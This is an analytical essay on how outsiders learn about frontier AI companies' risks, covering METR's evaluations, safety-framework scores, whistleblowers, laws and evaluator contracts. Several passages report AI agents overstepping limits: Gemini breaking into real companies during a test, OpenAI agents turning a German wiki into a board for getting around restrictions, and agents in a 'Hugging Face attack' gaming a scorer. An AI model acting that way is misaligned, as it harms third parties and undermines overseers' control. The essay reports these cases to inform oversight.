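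But that reading would not keep Anthropic below the threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines a doubling as one year of progress that equals two years at the baseline rate, and it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The baseline is strict, though, because it includes the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that rate might not meet the threshold.

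The August risk report conflicts more clearly with METR's findings. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure of 1.97 is below two, but the uncertainty in any such measurement is far larger than 0.03. A reader told only "less than a factor of 2" would probably assume the figure was well below two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

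METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra interprets the assessment to mean that Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR published. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.

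### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered more detailed estimates of the acceleration, forecasts for future models and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

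The omitted information about bottlenecks matters most for predicting what happens next. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, which readers cannot see.

Most of METR's team on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but substantial disagreement remained, and researchers at Anthropic were also very unsure. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have helped choose between them, but because they can't see the material, they also can't judge how strong the dissenters' case was.

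Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day of publication in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold forecasts of test scores, since a rival would learn much less from these about how to achieve the scores.

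McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy and what new safety measures it would take. The analysis had not appeared by 12 November, when Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing of 10 November gave the company's conclusion about the threshold, but not which future models the company meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

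Dario Amodei set out some of the safety measures on 30 November, in a second essay on slowing AI development. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins.

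## Evidence that does not need the company's consent

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's research was progressing only because Anthropic agreed to show it the records, and Anthropic then decided how much of that evidence the public could read. Other evidence reaches the public without the company's consent. Anyone can read the safety policies that companies publish. Employees sometimes speak out even when their employer objects, and journalists and independent researchers find incidents that a company has concealed. Governments can demand information by law, although they often don't publish what they receive.

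### Scoring what companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks, and twelve have done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

The researchers used 65 criteria, drawn mostly from practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, one researcher looked for relevant passages in the company's framework and gave a score from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it addresses it partially and 75% if it covers it in substantial detail. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two other researchers then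 checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

In the group on identifying risks, for example, Meta got 41% for modelling how a catastrophe might happen, the highest score of any company. It had published specific scenarios, including one in which AI breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. But it got no more than 10% each for explaining why it left other dangers out of its framework and for looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Its weighted score for the group was 23%. It scored 27%, 20% and 15% in the other three groups, and the average of the four is 21%.

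| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

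The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. A fairer comparison is with the bottom row, which shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any competitor had already written on each point. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

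These scores show which weaknesses each company has, which readers could not learn from METR's assessment of four companies. They also cover xAI, which did not take part in that assessment. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any score they disagree with against the framework, which they cannot do for findings that METR based on private records.

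The method still depends on companies choosing to publish a framework. Six companies that made the promise in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one, so they have no score. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise. A company with a poor framework can therefore look worse in the rankings than a company with none.

Even a detailed commitment is weak evidence of what a company does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where it would normally share them. Other companies may do more than they write down. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high. Anthropic scored highest, but readers of its policy could not have known that it would miscount its staff survey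 on Opus 4.6.

The rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third with 24%. The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

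### What employees know

Employees already know much of what an outside evaluator has to ask for. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, but only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

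The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to go to the public until then. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, and that it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors.

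The proposed independent organisation would have heard directly from staff. METR does some of the same work, but it relies mostly on what companies agree to share. In 2025 campaigners took up a narrower demand, that AI companies publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Unless a company does so, outsiders cannot tell whether it offers the kind of process the letter called for.

Insiders can reveal things that an invited inquiry leaves out. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether anyone at OpenAI had raised objections beforehand. In October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the House wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about such objections. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which relies on reporting by The New York Times. Two employees reportedly warned executives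 months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and were told that tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter in August.

If this account is right, OpenAI's own staff had pointed out the weakness, so the company did not simply overlook an unfamiliar danger. The agents' transcripts could not have shown that staff gave these warnings. But the public has the account at third hand, from a letter by politicians that relays a newspaper's report of what employees said. The warnings themselves are not public, and they might have been anything from a detailed report to a passing complaint.

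### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak.

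Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then the chief scientist of Redwood Research and had been one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny ever sharing such information with anyone outside OpenAI.

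OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." In its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company also says that it found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

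Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

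Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The two sides' claims conflict less than they seem to, since an employee could have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about how to do it. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. OpenAI also says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not explain why the company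 would not give a written explanation to the three researchers, who say they never received one.

The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would make sense, because staff cannot learn from OpenAI's public statements what kind of contact would get them fired. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside groups. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would say this whether or not it meant it, and considers the rules an important early test.

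This matters for embedded evaluators too. If engineers become nervous about talking to them, evaluators would learn less even if the company gave them all the access it promised.

The law offers these employees little protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), he adds that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not be protected. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so on his reading an employee who talks to them depends on the company's permission. Anthropic has given its staff written permission, within limits, to talk to the METR team in its offices.

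### Incidents that Google and OpenAI had not disclosed

In May 2026 the security firm Irregular tested how well Google's Gemini could hack. Irregular told the model to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and left internet access open by mistake. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. It also found login credentials in public online repositories and used them to enter the systems of two other companies.

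According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google publicly confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked in September, and said it had not needed to tell the public because they caused no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because companies with such programmes invite the attacks, and these three had not. Google did notify the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

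Until then, Google had been one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Someone comparing the companies' public records in August would have thought Google's was unusually good. METR's assessment could not have corrected this impression, because it covered Google's agents only until mid-March.

The Journal's report established that the break-ins happened, but readers have only Google's word that Gemini stopped each time it realised the systems were real. The claim matters because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly carried on in a similar test after it suspected its target was a real company. An evaluator with the transcripts could check when Gemini first showed signs of doubt and what it did next.

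Two researchers uncovered another incident without help from the company or a newspaper. In August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found that, starting in late May, agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The agents had turned parts of the site into a message board where they exchanged advice on completing technical tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

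The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents was circumstantial but fairly strong. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business), which relays a Reuters report, says about half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents were its own.

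Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some employees who wanted to investigate closely had met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It says the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in its report on that incident.

Von Arx and Byrd, who needed nobody's agreement about what to study, found the wiki in the same month that METR and Redwood were at OpenAI's offices. METR and Redwood could not have looked for earlier message boards, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

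They also had much less evidence. They saw only what the agents had written on the wiki, and they acknowledged that the agents' chains of thought would probably reveal much more about their motives, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack, and concluded from it that most of those agents wanted to learn about the scorer. Outsiders can also find only incidents that leave traces where they can look. If an agent takes over a company's internal servers, as OpenAI says happened on 19 July, a search of the public internet may find nothing.

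Exposure may also push companies to disclose more. Less than two weeks after Von Arx and Byrd published their findings, OpenAI released a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned behaviour. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. OpenAI also had other reasons to do this, including the Hugging Face attack and pressure from politicians.

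### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives legal force to the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers their internal use of AI, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty could also encourage companies to write vaguer commitments, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

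Goyal and colleagues say SB 53's incident rules did not apply to the Hugging Face attack because the law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack injured nobody, and it grew out of an evaluation.

Exempting evaluations from reporting is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. But the exemption makes little sense once an agent has left the test and broken into someone else's systems. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026 mostly began in cybersecurity tests, so a law that exempts tests will miss many of the incidents that matter. A better rule would depend on where the effects occurred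 rather than on what the agent was doing when it started.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

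| Rule or inquiry | What it covers | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Critical incidents and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents and quarterly summaries | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Safety frameworks | The EU's AI Office |
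| California attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI | Cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models | State investigators |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Safety practices at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies | Federal investigators |

Most of this information goes to officials, not the public. From 2027 California must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, which will help show how common serious incidents are. Because the summary will not identify the companies, readers will not learn which developer had the incidents, which was also the main drawback of METR's combined report on four companies.

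None of the state laws gives an outside evaluator a right to enter a company. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies. Under every voluntary arrangement, the company might not invite the evaluator back. An audit that the company could not refuse would remove that threat, but its value would still depend on who chose the auditor and what the law entitled the auditor to see.

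The two inquiries in the table have legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked. Investigators with a subpoena can demand internal messages about why OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and a company that refuses may have to defend its refusal in court. The 20 House Democrats who asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November could not compel a reply, because they wrote as individual members of Congress.

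Legal investigators, however, want to know whether a company broke the law or misled people. They might have little interest in questions that matter to safety researchers, such as why an agent came to prioritize passing a test over staying within its limits. Their work usually stays confidential until it ends in a lawsuit or a settlement. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks of it, and an official investigation would struggle to publish that quickly.

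### Reviews that only the government sees

In August 2026, according to Semafor, the White House told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish even its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models, though it planned to hold a public event to promote the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why.

A government has good reasons to keep some results of such a review secret. If testers find that a model can attack a particular kind of industrial system, officials can warn the operators before criminals learn of it. Companies may also hand over more sensitive material if they know the government will not share it. The same reasoning justifies many of the redactions in METR's reports.

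Hiding the framework is much harder to justify, because the rules for a review need not contain any company's secrets. People learn almost nothing from hearing that a model has been reviewed if they do not know what the government tests for, what result would worry it, or what it would do about a dangerous model. METR's reports have had many redactions, but METR has generally described its methods and the kind of access it had. The UK AI Security Institute has published how well models did on its cyber ranges, including when the results were alarming.

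Secrecy could also weaken the reviews. Some in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than what the previous administration had proposed. People who want stricter oversight might worry that officials could quietly approve a model they should have stopped. Nobody outside the briefing can check either concern without seeing the rules.

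## Who decides what is published

Officials decide for themselves what to publish about a government review. When a company invites an evaluator in, the two negotiate a contract that sets who can cut what from the report. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually write a separate contract for each evaluator, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that companies can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Most of what outsiders know about these terms comes from evaluators who described them when they published.

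### What the contracts have allowed

OpenAI described its usual rules in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Evaluators could publish freely about a model that was already on sale. Findings from tests before release fell under a confidentiality agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards. A year later, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to post its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

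Other agreements have given evaluators more freedom, as the table shows.

| Engagement | What the company could remove | Company had to approve the text | Evaluator could disclose removals | Company could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Anything it would not approve | Yes | Not reported | In effect, by refusing approval |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, March to October 2026 | Anything it would not approve | Yes | METR reported in October that there were none | In effect, by using its veto |
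| METR's assessment of four companies, May 2026 | Non-public information about itself | No | Yes, where METR thought them highly relevant | Yes, silently, until it approved the use of its information |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Any non-public information | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Sensitive information | Not reported | No | Not reported |
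| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | Non-public evidence | No | Yes | Not reported |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | No | Yes, and METR can say whether they were justified | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Not reported | Yes, and Apollo can explain their effect | Not reported |

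A right to approve the text gives a company much more power than a right to redact it. A company that can only redact has to leave the evaluator's judgement in place, and under most of these agreements readers can learn that something is missing. A company with a right of approval can delay the report until it likes the wording, and readers never see the dispute. But redaction can also badly damage a report, as it did METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace.

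The terms for publishing have not improved steadily. METR published its assessment of four companies without anyone's approval, but five months later Anthropic could still veto a METR review. METR and Redwood could tell readers about redactions in their Hugging Face report in August, but Channel NewsAsia reports that they could not independently disclose redactions in their October summary of OpenAI's monitoring.

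### Why companies want control

To judge a company's most dangerous models, evaluators need to see some of its most valuable secrets. If an evaluator published evidence that a model improved quickly because of one change in its training, rivals could copy the change, including those with weaker safeguards, and the report could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Anthropic made a similar argument when it redacted METR's assessment of the company's research pace.

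The same few evaluators also work with competing AI companies. METR has handled private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a researcher who has seen how one company solved a problem still knows the solution when she works with another. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies were worried about evaluators on their premises taking information to competitors. Reuters also noted that technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing such information without consent, so it is ordinary for AI companies to want this particular restriction.

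Publishing details of a security weakness is dangerous while someone can still exploit it. When METR and Redwood published their summary of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, they had not verified the company's fixes. A full account could have helped an attacker or a misbehaving agent.

Publicity can also make people less candid. An engineer who expects to read her own words in a public report will probably say less, and the company's lawyers may want to be present. Companies also face legal risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit gives other companies a strong motive to tell evaluators as little as possible. Evaluators who could not promise to keep some things private might never hear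 about them.

These are good reasons to redact particular facts, but weak reasons to let a company approve an evaluator's conclusions. For example, an evaluator who writes that a determined agent could probably get past a company's monitoring reveals no trade secret and gives an attacker little practical help.

### How METR guards what it learns

Companies have less reason to fear leaks if evaluators protect company secrets well. According to METR (2026), only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can run the model or read its outputs, and they use a private copy of METR's software that nobody else can open. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews. METR's policy warns staff about easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or using knowledge from work to forecast on a public prediction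 market. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model is a mistake, because someone could ask about each company in turn and work out which ones have given METR access.

METR also restricts what its staff say about AI companies. They can comment only on the basis of public information, and except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having a certain ability. This protects the companies, but when someone makes a misleading claim about a company, the outsiders who are best placed to correct it may have to keep quiet.

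METR had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but considers both near-misses. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app controlling the agents disabled the login check, and an attacker stole a key for using public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large experiments and had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

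The May incident came closer to exposing companies' secrets. Hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weak points and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of test results open to queries, and a bug could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The database also held some data from sensitive models, which METR had included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

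METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

The incidents give companies a fair reason to limit what is stored on evaluators' systems, but not to control what evaluators publish, because approving every word of a report doesn't make a company safer from hackers. OpenAI dealt with the risk of theft more directly in the summer by having researchers from METR and Redwood work on devices that never left its building.

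### Why evaluators object

The facts a company most wants to keep secret are often the ones an outsider needs to judge the risk. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a company may treat its training methods and a model's architecture as trade secrets, but METR needed information about both to judge how far to trust the models' chains of thought.

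Contracts can turn this overlap into nearly full control. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company treats nearly everything an evaluator learns on its premises as confidential, this clause works much like a right to approve the whole report.

Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften a report before anyone asks them to. Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know they are expected to give something in return for their unusual access, even if nobody says so.

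The Hugging Face inquiry shows how hard this influence is to see from outside. METR and Redwood said they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of these changes probably improved the report, since a company knows its own systems and can catch mistakes. But readers of the final text cannot tell which changes fixed errors and which gave in to OpenAI's preferences. If the evaluators had moved an awkward finding from the first page to a much later one, a list of redactions would not have shown it.

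### Promises in September and negotiations in October

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", the right to decide their conclusions and wording without the company's approval.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Control over findings is of little use to evaluators who have too little access to find anything, or who expect to lose access if they publish.

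On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge was one of four measures in a one-page document that did not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm, showing it a single product and approving every word of its report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they would report to.

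In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For firms it had not worked with, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether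 it had made major redactions.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply does not rule out that the description was accurate for some of its discussions. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR's team could publish without its approval, but it kept the right to approve reports from evaluators in its lowest tier. If new evaluators misunderstand what they see, as they may well do, a right to comment would be enough to deal with that. The approval right also applies when evaluators have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, because Anthropic decides whether to give them more access later.

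OpenAI's reply describes a reasonable standard, but the terms for METR and Redwood's summary of its monitoring, which came out two weeks after these talks, fell short of it.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will also cover questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

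The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can publish a finding from these conversations only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is much better than silence, but readers may not learn much from it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week, and OpenAI will not confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether there was a serious lapse or the engineer had misremembered.

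OpenAI can also limit what the evaluators learn. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but has not been pre-approved by the company. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale adds that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

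Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and can in many cases approve each member of the research team. Withholding a document can hide more than redacting it, because an evaluator who does not know the document exists cannot tell readers it is missing.

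Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each organisation. Some differences make sense because the four study different things. Goodfire's main audience, for instance, is OpenAI's researchers. But one restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Zvi reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

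OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi considers that plausible, but thinks the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. The accord requires so little that OpenAI can meet its standard and still break Altman's promise.

### What a silent withdrawal hides

METR's assessment of four companies allowed participants to withdraw without public disclosure. Readers can sometimes see where a report has been redacted, but they would have no sign that a company had taken part and withdrawn.

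Suppose 100 companies join an assessment and the evaluator finds a serious problem at 20 of them. Ten of those 20 withdraw. Four of the other 80 also withdraw, for unrelated reasons such as the demands on their staff.

| | Bad finding | No bad finding | Share with a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that joined | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Stayed | 10 | 76 | 11.6% |
| Withdrew | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The published report would show serious problems at 11.6% of the companies, when the true figure is 20%. Readers would underestimate how common the problems are even if everything in the report about each company were accurate.

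If the evaluator announced withdrawals, readers would know that a company that withdrew had a 71% chance of having a serious problem. If withdrawals are silent, readers can't distinguish those 14 companies from companies that never took part. Suppose the evaluator never approached another 100 companies, and 20 of them also have a serious problem. Then 30 of the 114 companies missing from the report, or 26%, would have a serious problem, and readers could infer very little from a company's absence.

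The evaluator could instead publish the number of withdrawals without naming anyone. Readers who knew that 14 of 100 companies had withdrawn could work out that between 10 and 24 of the 100 had a serious problem. But withholding names would not protect anyone's identity in an industry with so few frontier companies. If five joined and four finished, people could easily guess which one had withdrawn.

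The real rates are unknown, and the effect would disappear if companies with bad findings were no more likely to withdraw than the others. Forbidding silent withdrawal would also lead some companies to refuse to join. A reasonable compromise is to announce an assessment when it starts, as METR could do with its reviews of Anthropic in March and May. The company could still stop the report, but people would ask what had happened to it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* goes further by describing, before the work is finished, what Transluce plans to assess, what it expects to publish and what conditions its staff will work under.

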